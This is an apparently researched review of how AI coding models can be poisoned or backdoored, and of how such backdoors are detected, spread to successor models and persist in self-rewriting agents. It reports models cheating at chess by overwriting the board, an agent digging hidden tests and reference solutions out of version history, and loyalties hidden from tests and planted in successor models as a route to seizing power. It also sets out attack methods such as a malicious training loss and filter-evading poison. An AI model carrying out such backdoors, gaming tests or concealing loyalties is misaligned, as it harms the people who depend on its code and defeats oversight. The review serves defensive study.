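Banerjee and Aarne use the figure of 250 documents to show how accurate a filter would have to be to keep poison out. They imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters, similar to public estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. A common rule of thumb, 20 training tokens per parameter, gives a corpus of 100 trillion tokens. They assume poisoned documents average 1,150 tokens, so 250 of them contain 287,500 tokens.

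If a filter catches a fraction *r* of poisoned tokens, an attacker who needs *n* of them to get through has to place *n* / (1 − *r*). A filter that catches 99.9% therefore forces the attacker to place a thousand times as many as they would without a filter.

| Poison the filter catches | Documents to place | Tokens to place | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,500 | 0.00000029% |
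| 99% | 25,000 | 28.75 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287.5 million | 0.00029% |

Banerjee and Aarne conclude that even an extraordinarily good filter would let through enough poisoned data to compromise a model. But the attack is harder than it looks from the percentages, because the attacker would have to publish 250,000 documents where a developer will collect them, without anyone noticing a pattern. A filter that good would probably stop a lone attacker, but perhaps not a state that can generate text automatically and spread it over many sites.

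The calculation's biggest assumption is that 250 documents would still be enough in a model almost 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained. It also assumes that producing gibberish is a fair stand-in for the behavior an attacker wants, and that the backdoor survives post-training. The document length is uncertain too. Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens, which would raise the last row to 420 million tokens, or 0.00042% of the corpus.

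Treating the filter's accuracy as fixed is also a simplification. An attacker who knows how the filter works may need little more than the original 250 documents. But a developer who catches one poisoned document can search for others like it, which makes mass-produced poison riskier to use.

The calculation also assumes that the filter never discards harmless text. If it discarded 1% of that text, the developer would lose a trillion tokens, about 3,500 for every token of poison in the last row. Developers are unlikely to accept that, so they may have to settle for a filter that misses more poison.

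Some of these problems matter less if the goal is to learn that an attack happened, since a single poisoned example can be enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, rate random samples of 100 training conversations for how concerning they looked. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% of the data was poisoned, one in three of the conversations with the highest rating was. These results are encouraging for small fine-tuning datasets, but 3% is roughly 20,000 times the share of poison that worked in Souly's largest models. A random sample of 100 documents from those models' training data would almost certainly contain no poison.

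### Poison that looks like clean data

A filter can only remove poison that differs in some recognisable way from clean data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) produced poison that their filters could not detect. They used a system prompt to tell a model to love a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and had it answer tens of thousands of everyday prompts as briefly as possible. They then removed every answer in which a keyword search or another model found a trace of the subject. The remaining answers were short and looked unremarkable. For example, when asked to explain what an API is, the model had replied "A software intermediary." Yet other models fine-tuned on these answers often began to name the subject as their favourite.

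The team then told a filter model exactly how the attack worked and which subject it promoted, information that no real defender would have. The model still flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate at which the filters in these tests flagged clean examples by mistake. The same kinds of filter had caught all the poison in an older attack that used a strange trigger word, so weak filters don't explain the failure.

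Having another model rewrite every answer did not solve the problem either. GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of the relevant tests when the team trained it on the Reagan data with only a random tenth removed, compared with 64% after the fully informed filter and 60% after the rewriting. A classifier that the team had trained on real samples of the poison eliminated the preference for Stalin but not the preferences for the other three subjects.

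Phantom Transfer can also create a backdoor. In one version, models favoured Catholicism mainly when the question mentioned Reagan, although the training data contained no obvious reference to either.

Unlike Souly and colleagues, Draganov and colleagues found that the share of poisoned examples mattered, not their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Someone who posts text on the web could hardly reach a 40% share, but an employee who handles fine-tuning data or a company that sells it could. Draganov and colleagues did not test coding, and a fondness for Reagan is much vaguer than a specific error in a login check. They also could not identify which features of the text carry the preference, which makes it hard to judge whether the method would extend to code.

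Betley and colleagues described inductive backdoors in 2025. According to Banerjee and Aarne's summary, a model can learn both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from its examples, so neither has to appear in the training data. A filter that looks for trigger phrases or insecure code would then find nothing. Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for detecting either inductive backdoors or Phantom Transfer. In a partial exception, Draganov and colleagues found that a filter model told exactly what to look for caught all the poison in two datasets from Betley's work, though a defender with that much information would already have solved most of the problem.

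### Was DeepSeek R1 really poisoned?

Pliny the Liberator claims to have poisoned DeepSeek R1. If true, this would be important because it would show that poisoned data can get through a real company's filtering and post-training. Banerjee and Aarne present the claim as fact, but it is based on Pliny's own account.

Confirming the claim would require finding Pliny's text in DeepSeek's training data, and preferably also showing that a similar model trained without it responded differently. Banerjee and Aarne report neither kind of evidence, so other explanations are still possible. People regularly get past models' safety restrictions with unusual prompts and no poisoning, and a model with web search can read a planted text while answering. The claim may be true, but the evidence is too weak to count it as a demonstrated case of poisoning.

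### Testing what the model does

If filters can miss poisoned training data, a developer has to examine the finished model. The simplest approach is black-box testing, which means studying the model's replies to inputs without looking inside it. This works badly for backdoors, because the model behaves normally until it receives a trigger that the tester usually doesn't know.

Lamerton and Roger found that auditors using black-box methods could hardly tell a model with a narrow secret loyalty from a normal one unless they knew whom it favoured. Even then, they usually missed the loyalty.

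Draganov and colleagues also found backdoors hard to detect. When a poisoned model's new preference was always active, they could expose it by asking about the model's favourite things. A second model, acting as judge, flagged the poisoned model in every trial, compared with 30% of trials for a clean model. The same questions worked much less well when the preference depended on a trigger. Petri, an automated tool in which one model interrogates another, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones, with or without a trigger.

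A company that uses a coding model can slightly improve its chances of detecting planted flaws by testing the situations an attacker would most want to target, as Mada recommends. A bank, for instance, could ask the model for the same change many times, both in its real files and in copies without the bank's name and other identifying details, and compare how often each set of answers contains vulnerabilities. That might reveal a trigger based on the name, but it would miss one based on something the copies still contain, such as the structure of a payment system. The bank would also need many runs to tell a planted flaw from the model's normal errors.

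### Looking inside the model

Investigators who have a model's weights can also study its activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text. One tool for this is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed factor and adds up the results. Researchers choose the factors so that the total is high in one kind of situation and low in another.

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested probes on sleeper-agent models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes detected when a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The researchers could build a working probe without knowing the trigger, using general pairs of contrasting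 statements unrelated to it.

A coding service could run a probe like this on every request and raise an alarm before the flawed code reached anyone. But a probe with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to manage. If one reply in a million were malicious and the probe wrongly flagged one normal reply in a hundred, engineers would face about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. The researchers had also created the sleeper agents themselves. Lamerton and Roger note that it is still unclear whether simple probes would work on a model that somebody had trained adversarially to deceive.

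Being able to detect a trigger inside a model also doesn't guarantee being able to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features that people can examine one at a time. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but these did not necessarily control the switch. Turning off certain features in the main stream of information between the model's layers could suppress the French or German, and turning on some features produced the foreign language without any trigger. An investigator who finds the part of a model that reacts to a trigger may therefore still need to find the part that produces the bad behaviour.

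### Reconstructing the trigger

An investigator who recovers the trigger can set off the backdoor and see what it does. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for models with public weights.

The scanner exploits models' tendency to memorise some of their poisoned examples. It has the model generate text without being given a question, which may reproduce parts of these examples, and looks for recurring strings. It then ranks the strings by how they affect the model's output and its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next one.

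*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models when the backdoor always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all of them. The test closest to a compromised coding system used six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger, and the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of them. The largest model evaluated had 14 billion parameters.

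The scanner's reliance on memorised text is a weakness. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that step alone, on a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated samples was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. That sample did stand out when the researchers scored all the samples with their own method, which compares the suspect model with another model. Combining the two approaches may therefore work better than free generation alone.

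*ToxScreen* (2026) describes a more direct search, which tries many candidate words and measures how often each makes the model misbehave. In tests on models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Some unplanted words also scored high, but a second measurement could screen out most of them. When the trigger was a concept instead of a word, the search could identify only the general category, because other words in the category also set off the backdoor.

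That kind of imprecision can help a defender. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful replies, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered. An investigator might therefore find a backdoor by chance, without the exact trigger. But this depends on how the attacker trained the model. The models that Souly and colleagues poisoned mostly ignored phrases that resembled the trigger, and an attacker can deliberately train a model to do this.

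Methods that search for a fixed output are hard to apply to coding models. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains why using BAIT, an earlier scanner that tries every token in the model's vocabulary as the start of a reply. If the model then continues with the same text whatever the prompt, BAIT treats that text as the attacker's payload. This could work for a payload like Mada's "Hacked" line, but a missing permission check looks different in every program. An attacker may also have trained the model to write a certain flaw whenever a common task comes up. In that case there is no separate trigger to reconstruct, and it is better to look for vulnerabilities in the code the model writes.

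### Removing a backdoor without finding the trigger

A developer who suspects a backdoor but can't find the trigger may still be able to weaken it. One method is targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this method improved backdoor removal in the models researchers tested, without knowledge of the triggers. Continued training on clean data may help too, though it worked slowly and unevenly in experiments by Souly and colleagues.

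It is hard to know whether an attempt to remove a backdoor has worked. Researchers who planted the trigger themselves can try it again, but a developer who never found the trigger can't. *Sleeper Agents* showed that a model can pass its tests after retraining and still have the backdoor. If the developer has an earlier copy of the model that she trusts, going back to it is safer than trying to repair the suspect one.

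## How could one compromised coding system affect the software and models built with it?

A compromised coding model's effects can spread through the software people build with it, the code that trains new models, and the text it writes for their training data. Restoring a trusted copy of the model stops the compromised version from writing new flaws, but by then that version may have written code for thousands of organisations and helped train its successor.

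### Flaws in shipped software

Intelligence services have long planted flaws in software one product at a time. Banerjee and Aarne point out that this is inefficient because each target needs its own operation and defenders often patch a flaw before anyone can use it. An altered coding model could plant flaws in every project where developers use it, with no extra work by the attacker.

War on the Rocks, a site about defence and foreign policy, uses an imagined command-and-control system to illustrate how many projects one compromised coding system might affect. The vendor's developers write parts of the system with Claude Code, Copilot or Cursor. Their program depends on open-source frameworks, which depend on hundreds of packages maintained by small teams of volunteers. The volunteers use the same AI tools, and in February 2026 Anthropic was giving Claude Code to up to 10,000 open-source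 maintainers. A vendor that banned its own developers from using AI tools could therefore still ship a lot of AI-written code.

Two banks, or a main system and a backup from another supplier, don't usually have the same bug in their own code, because different people wrote it. Organisations rarely think about this protection, but it is weakened if one model writes the login code for both systems. They can then share a weakness without sharing any files, and tools that check products for known vulnerable packages would find no shared package.

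Models that anyone can download are another shared dependency. McDanel notes that community members maintain thousands of models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. An attacker could publish an altered version of a popular model there and wait for others to build on it.

For the attack to succeed, the model has to write the flaw into the right project, the flaw has to get past review and testing, and the attacker has to find it in the finished product. The attacker knows what kind of flaw to look for but normally doesn't know where the model has put it, so they have to search each product. That search is easy if the flaw is always the same, but then a defender who finds one copy can quickly find the others. A flaw that varies is harder for both of them to find.

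Researchers have demonstrated only the first step, with models that add planted code in chosen situations. The later steps are plausible because accidental vulnerabilities often get through review and attackers find them.

### Would recovery mean starting again?

Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical attack set in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at the top US technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers steal login details from engineers at a leading AI company, study its data filters, and fill public code repositories with poisoned data designed to pass them. The company then trains its next coding agent on this data.

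The agent adds subtle bugs only when it detects signs of an American project, such as naming styles that federal contractors use. The bugs include mistakes in handling unusual logins, memory errors, and race conditions, which are faults that depend on the exact timing of two operations. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies ship the code, and Chinese agencies use the flaws to take control of financial, military and industrial systems.

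The AI company takes about nine months to discover the problem. Everyone then treats every system updated in that time as compromised. Government and industry end up "effectively rewriting years of infrastructure from scratch" because nobody can tell safe code from poisoned code.

Nine months of bad code could take years to rewrite because there would be so much of it. At the 45-fold pace that Anthropic reported for its engineers, one engineer's contributions over nine months would equal almost 34 years of work at her 2024 rate.

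Undoing the changes would not work well either. Developers keep a history of their code, so a company could restore the version from the day before the agent arrived. But that would remove nine months of security fixes along with the planted flaws, and attackers would know about many of the reopened holes. Other companies' software and the company's own databases might no longer work with the old version. In the scenario, the attackers already have administrator access to many systems, and replacing the flawed code wouldn't take that access away.

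The scenario's least convincing claim is that nobody could distinguish safe code from poisoned code. A defender can fix a vulnerability without knowing whether it was deliberate. She can also run the compromised agent thousands of times on copies of her own projects to learn what kinds of flaws it adds and where. If she finds that American projects trigger it, she can give other code a lower priority. She could then rewrite small, critical parts such as login checks and search the rest with tools unrelated to the suspect agent.

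That would still be a huge job, especially for organisations that kept no record of which code the agent wrote. It would be much harder if the agent chose its flaws to suit each project, because rerunning the agent would reveal fewer patterns. But for the relatively simple backdoor in the scenario, a long search through the code in order of priority seems more realistic than rewriting everything.

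### A hidden objective in the training code

AI companies use coding models to write some of the software that trains new models. A compromised model could try to alter this software so that its successor also has a backdoor.

Training software repeatedly calculates a loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) showed that an attacker can create a backdoor by changing only the code that calculates the loss. The paper calls the attack blind because the attacker doesn't see the training data, watch the training or have access to the finished model.

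The altered code first calculates the normal loss on a batch of training examples. It then makes copies of some examples, adds the trigger to them, replaces the right answers with the ones the attacker wants, and calculates a second loss on these copies. The training software receives a weighted sum of the two:

total loss = α₀ × normal loss + α₁ × backdoor loss

The attacker can add a third loss term that penalises the model for showing signs that backdoor detectors look for. The rest of the training software stays the same and reduces the total loss as usual.

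An attacker who can't see the model has trouble choosing the coefficients, α₀ and α₁. If α₁ is too small, the model won't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model will get worse at its normal task and somebody may notice. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore had the code calculate the coefficients during training. For each loss, the code computes the gradient, which shows how the loss changes as each weight changes. It then chooses nonnegative coefficients that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as small as possible. A small enough step based on this combination reduces both losses, if any step can.

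The team tried the attack on several small models that classified images or text.

| Normal task | Hidden behaviour | Accuracy on the normal task, clean and altered | Success at the hidden behaviour, clean and altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects in photographs | Label any image with a certain pixel pattern "hen" | 65.3%, 65.3% | 0%, 99% |
| Read two-digit numbers | Multiply the digits when a pattern is present | 95.8%, 96.0% | 1%, 95% |
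| Count faces | Identify four particular people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |
| Judge whether film reviews are positive | Call any review that mentions Ed Wood positive | 91.4%, 91.3% | 53%, 98% |

The film-review model is the closest to a compromised coding model because its trigger, the name Ed Wood, occurs naturally. Critics mention Wood, a director famous for bad films, without any help from an attacker. Overall accuracy hardly changed because only a few reviews in the test set mentioned him.

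Tests of the training software could miss the change too. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests for three popular training libraries checked the dimensions of the loss but not its value. The value is hard to test because training on graphics chips doesn't give exactly the same result every time. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) says that the malicious loss is designed to preserve normal training behaviour, so unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately, would not detect it.

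The attack leaves evidence. A reviewer can read its code, although a large training library has tens of thousands of blocks of code. The attack also slows training and uses more memory, which an engineer may notice if she knows what is normal for her hardware and settings. A leading AI company probably knows this, since even a small slowdown in a large training run is expensive.

A compromised coding model would have to be assigned to edit the right file, disguise the change as ordinary work, and get it past review and into the real training run. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote their malicious code themselves, so they tested none of these steps. Their language model had only 82 million parameters. Automatically inserting a name into a film review is also much easier than turning sound code into code with a subtle vulnerability. A simple substitution, such as one encryption setting for another,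 would be more practical. The method works in principle, but these experiments are far from demonstrating a coding model that secretly adds a backdoor to its successor.

An attacker could also interfere after training by tampering with the machine-learning compiler, the program that turns a trained model into efficient instructions for a particular chip. The compiler could then insert a hidden response to a trigger into those instructions, much as Thompson's compiler changed the login program. The training code would be clean, and the stored weights would still match their published hash. Testing the model's accuracy, or comparing its answers before and after compilation, could reveal the change only if the test inputs happened to include the trigger.

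### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote. In the simplest case, a compromised model adds flawed code to this text, alongside the cue that triggered it, such as a company name. The new model could then learn the same backdoor, just as it could from examples planted by a person. A filter that checks code for vulnerabilities has at least some chance of finding the flawed code.

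Such a filter would miss subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues named and reported in 2025. A model can acquire a trait from another model's output even when that output seems unrelated to the trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists without telling it anything about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it says "cat" much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

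Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but only for certain animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from Alibaba. A preference for owls passed from teacher to student when both came from the same base model, but it did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

There is a mathematical reason a shared starting point should help transfer the teacher's preference for owls. The instruction or training that creates this preference changes how the teacher processes everything, including lists of numbers. If the student starts with the same weights, learning to imitate the teacher's lists moves its weights in a similar direction to the teacher's, so it picks up some of the preference. In a model with different weights, training on the same lists may move the weights in an unrelated direction. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for models with identical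 initial weights under certain conditions.

A liking for owls is simple and harmless, so these experiments didn't show whether a backdoor could spread the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3.5-9B in *Beyond Owls*. They trained teachers to answer in French if a question contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. The teachers then generated lists of numbers, with no names or French. After training on about 90,000 of these lists, the students answered in French 23.5% of the time when the question contained a woman's name, and never when it contained a man's name or no name.

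The students had therefore learned both a behaviour and its trigger without seeing either. The backdoor was much weaker than in the teachers: the students answered 15.0% to 38.8% of the relevant questions in French, depending on the student, compared with 95.5% for the teachers. As well as the lists, the researchers had shown the students the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible next tokens at each point. When a student learned only from the lists, the team needed 4.5 million of them, and the rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%.

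Dubiński and colleagues also tested a task closer to what a coding agent does. They made a teacher model that cheated at a computer chess task, for example by overwriting the position on the board, and trained students on lists of numbers it generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of an unaltered teacher cheated no more than the original model.

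Neither experiment involved flawed code. The researchers also don't know how much these effects matter in commercial training, where datasets are larger and more varied. They suggest that the greater size and variety could strengthen the transfer, but they did not test this.

### Does the effect need a shared base model?

The shared base matters because it determines which future models a compromised model could affect in this way. Several teams have tested this condition since 2025, with mixed results.

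Two tests found no transfer between different models. Dubiński and colleagues trained Nvidia's Nemotron model on unrelated answers from a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters, but Nemotron didn't get any better at counting them. It could learn the skill when they taught it directly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for cats, dogs and tigers and found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, an open model family.

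In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer between different models, using families of small models that share some features of their initial training but not others. A preference for an animal could pass from teacher to student through number lists even when the models differed in their initial weights, training data, size or design, but the effect was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group. Among those students, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. When the initial weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% of students passed that test, with a median increase of 0.8 points, though a few increases were much larger, up to 61.1 points.

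*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap in larger models. A Qwen model that had been told to love cats wrote a million lists of numbers. After training on these lists, another Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama model did so in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000. Each setting had only one training run.

Preferences pass between model families more easily when the teacher model writes ordinary text instead of numbers. The short, unremarkable answers in Draganov and colleagues' Phantom Transfer data, which their filters failed to catch, passed preferences between families.

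The transfer can also be stronger when the student has access to the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues had students write text and learn from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. The hidden signal is easier to explain here, because the teacher may give the word "bear" a higher probability even where it doesn't appear in the text. When the researchers excluded animal names from the calculation, almost none of the preference passed from one Pythia model to a larger one.

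Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning reliably passes on behaviour. Most experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. The effect also depended on the model's standing instructions. A student model trained with Qwen's default instructions named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with those instructions, but only 12.9% of the time with none, close to the original model's 8.9%.

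Tang and colleagues have since found the effect in a small Pythia model after training all its weights, so LoRA isn't always necessary. But an attacker would have trouble predicting whether a particular trait would survive a particular company's training.

A shared base would matter most after a company discovered a compromise. Suppose it goes back to a clean earlier copy of the model and repeats the later training with data that the compromised version wrote. Because the two versions share a base, the new one could acquire some of the old one's hidden behaviour even if every example looked harmless. It would be safer to discard that data along with the compromised model. If the company trained a new model from scratch, the experiments suggest that less of the behaviour would pass through number lists, but ordinary text could still be a risk.

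### Secret loyalties in successor models

A model that only writes text has no control over what its successor learns from it. A model that runs its successor's training could deliberately shape the result, check whether it had worked, and try again. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that this could let a hidden disposition to serve one person or group pass through many generations of models. Their argument has five premises:

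1. AI systems become able to do most of the work of developing new AI systems.
2. Someone with control over them tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal, and no other person finds out.
3. The new models keep the loyalty through the rest of their training and hide it during tests.
4. Those models build the same loyalty into the generation they develop, and so on.
5. A powerful institution such as the military eventually deploys a loyal generation, which helps its principal, the person it secretly serves, to seize power.

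Davidson and his co-authors consider leaders of AI companies the greatest risk, particularly if those leaders have already replaced many employees with AI systems that obey them. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a related scenario from Davidson's later work, in which loyal systems tamper with their own training pipelines so that their successors share the loyalty.

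The first premise is already partly true, since leading models increasingly automate the development of their successors, as *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* notes. But Davidson and colleagues have in mind systems that are better than the top human experts, well beyond the models of 2025. *Secretly Loyal AIs* argues that an attacker would wait for a model that could do something worthwhile, such as plant loyalties in future models. If so, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody intends to try.

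Banerjee, who co-wrote the AI integrity report with Aarne, sees a weakness in the second premise. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, he argues that the attacker would probably have to instruct an AI model doing research in fairly plain language. A company could therefore look for evidence of the plot in conversations between its staff and its models, which should be easier to understand than the work of a very capable AI system. This works only if someone other than the attacker controls the records, and senior executives may be able to bypass monitoring. If the first loyal model then acted on its own, the attacker might not have to give later generations any instructions that the company could find.

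The third premise is harder to satisfy than it looks. In Banerjee's example, an attacker adds a loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run, and the remaining three months of normal training might remove it. The attacker would therefore have to make the model resist changes to its loyalty, perhaps by having it pretend to hold the values its developers want. Adding the loyalty at the end of training wouldn't entirely avoid the problem, because companies keep updating their models after release.

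The model might also learn a different loyalty from the one the attacker intended. In Banerjee's example, someone tries to make a model favour Kim Jong Un on a few subjects, but it learns to support authoritarian governments in general, which would be much easier to notice. He doesn't expect this problem to stop attackers, because experiments with narrow loyalties have mostly produced the intended behaviour.

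That evidence isn't very strong. In one set of manual checks by Lamerton and Roger, the intended behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of 20 samples from their models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The smallest model already gave loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts 70% of the time before loyalty training.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites a product that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This example shows that a deployed model can defer to a particular individual, but not that anyone planted a hidden loyalty or that such a loyalty could pass to a successor model.

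The fourth premise requires the loyalty to survive being passed on repeatedly. Thompson's compiler copied its backdoor exactly, but every student model in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments had a weaker version of its teacher's trait. If each generation answered in French only a quarter as often as the one before, as the first students roughly did, the third generation of students would do so less than 2% of the time. An AI developer that planted the loyalty could avoid this decline by measuring the result and repeating the training, but it would need a reliable test for the loyalty. Banerjee points out that defenders might be able to find and use the same test.

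Banerjee also gives two reasons why defenders might stop a loyal model before it reached a powerful position. One is that there are few plausible principals. He estimates about 25 high-priority ones, such as heads of AI companies and senior officials, or 500 to 2,000 counting everyone with access to the training systems. Investigators could test a model for loyalty to each of them. But Lamerton and Roger's auditors usually missed a narrow loyalty even when they knew whom it favoured, so a short list of names won't help much without better tests.

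The other reason is that one attacker is unlikely to have compromised every leading company, so a government could have models from several companies check one another's work. This would fail if one company's models became much more capable than the others, because no comparable model could check them. Banerjee thinks such a lead is more likely than not.

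## Does tampering persist when a coding agent rewrites itself?

A hidden trait tends to weaken when it passes between models through training data, because each new model has to learn it afresh. A self-modifying agent avoids this relearning because it keeps the same weights and writes new versions of its own scaffold, each starting with the previous version's text and code. In September 2026, Roesner and Kohno published the most direct test so far of Thompson's idea on such agents. They found that an attacker who controlled only the practice tasks could get some agents to write a security flaw into their own instructions, and that the flaw usually stayed after the poisoned tasks were gone.

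### How an agent rewrites itself

A self-modifying agent attempts a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with automatic tests, and receives a score. A model then reads the transcripts of those attempts, and proposes and makes a change to the scaffold that might raise the score. The cycle repeats with the new version. Versions that score well are more likely to become the basis for later ones.

Roesner and Kohno studied three research systems that work this way. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) edits its own code and can give itself new tools. According to *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), it keeps an archive of earlier versions and can branch off from them, but it can't change the procedure that picks which version to build on. DGM's successor, Hyperagents, can also change how it improves itself, because a single editable program contains both the agent that does the tasks and the agent that writes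 the improvements (*Hyperagents*, 2026). The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) rewrites the instructions for its coding agent and always builds on its best-scoring version. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys many more such systems, including Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while working on a task.

In Roesner and Kohno's scenario, the starting agent is clean, and the attacker can't tamper with its scaffold or model. The attacker supplies only the benchmark, for example by publishing a new one or circulating an altered copy of a well-known one.

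### Tests that only insecure code can pass

Roesner and Kohno's main benchmark consisted of five short Python exercises in fetching data over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that websites use. A server proves its identity with a certificate, normally signed by a trusted authority. A program that doesn't check the certificate still fetches the data, but someone who can intercept the connection can pose as the server and read or change the traffic.

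The test servers in the poisoned benchmark used self-signed certificates, which no certificate authority has signed. Code could pass the tests only by turning off certificate checking. Developers sometimes do this for good reasons on internal test machines, so the benchmark did not look obviously malicious. The tasks never mentioned self-signed certificates, so the agent had to work out the problem from the error messages.

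The harm came from the general lessons the agents recorded. In one run, SICA added an instruction for its coding agent to turn off certificate checking whenever a task involved HTTPS. In another, the instruction was to provide a way to turn checking off "when needed", but the agent then turned it off every time.

To measure this, Roesner and Kohno gave each evolved agent ten new tasks, three times each. The tasks used ordinary public websites with valid certificates, and nothing in them suggested turning off the check. They also evolved agents on a clean benchmark that was identical except that its servers had trusted certificates. The table gives the number of flawed solutions out of 30 for each run.

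| System | Model | After the poisoned benchmark | After the clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM with an altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| DGM with an altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |
| DGM with an altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0, 0 | Not tested |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | Not tested |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30, 30 | 0, 0 |

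Chance can't plausibly explain the contrast between 30 and 0, even with one or two runs per row. SICA and Hyperagents needed no help from the researchers beyond the benchmark and a fix for an unrelated bug in Hyperagents. The instruction appeared within three generations in the SICA runs with Qwen and in both Hyperagents runs.

The flaw also appeared in tasks that did not resemble the practice exercises. Roesner and Kohno gave the agents five larger tasks in which fetching data was incidental, such as installing a package or looking up a city's coordinates. The contaminated agents turned off the check in 10 to 15 of 15 solutions, depending on the agent and on whether the task mentioned HTTPS in words. A contaminated version of Hyperagents did so even when the function it had to write was called "secure_fetch".

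### Why the Darwin Gödel Machine was harder to poison

In DGM, a model diagnoses failures, and its standard prompt tells it to suggest general improvements to the agent's coding and avoid fixes for particular tasks. In preliminary tests with that prompt, the agent never built a tool that supplies ready-made code for its solutions, which the attack depended on. Roesner and Kohno therefore rewrote the prompt to encourage such tools, which a real attacker in their scenario could not have done.

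The altered prompt led only one of three models, Qwen3.5-397B, to both build insecure tools and rely on them. Gpt-oss-120b built a tool that turned off the certificate check by default in one of its two runs, but it never used the tool on the new tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 built tools that kept the check on unless someone asked otherwise.

DGM's designers wrote the original prompt to stop the agent from tailoring itself to the benchmark, not for security. The prompt still seems to have been a useful defence, since the attack works by getting the agent to draw too broad a lesson from a few unusual tasks. But the experiments don't isolate the prompt's effect, because the three systems differ in many other ways.

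A stronger model isn't a reliable substitute. Sonnet 4.5, among the leading models in late 2025, resisted the attack in DGM but not in the other two systems. In early trials it also looked through the project's version history, which a weaker model might not have done, and found hidden tests and reference solutions that the software had accidentally left there. The reference solutions contained the flaw. The experiments used no newer Claude model, so they can't show how today's leading models would behave.

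### Which flaws the agents learned

The certificate flaw was the most successful of five that Roesner and Kohno tried. They dropped three after early tests with DGM, mostly because the model proposed a safe version of the code when it suggested a new tool. In some cases, the model wrote the flaw even without poisoning, so an attack would have added nothing.

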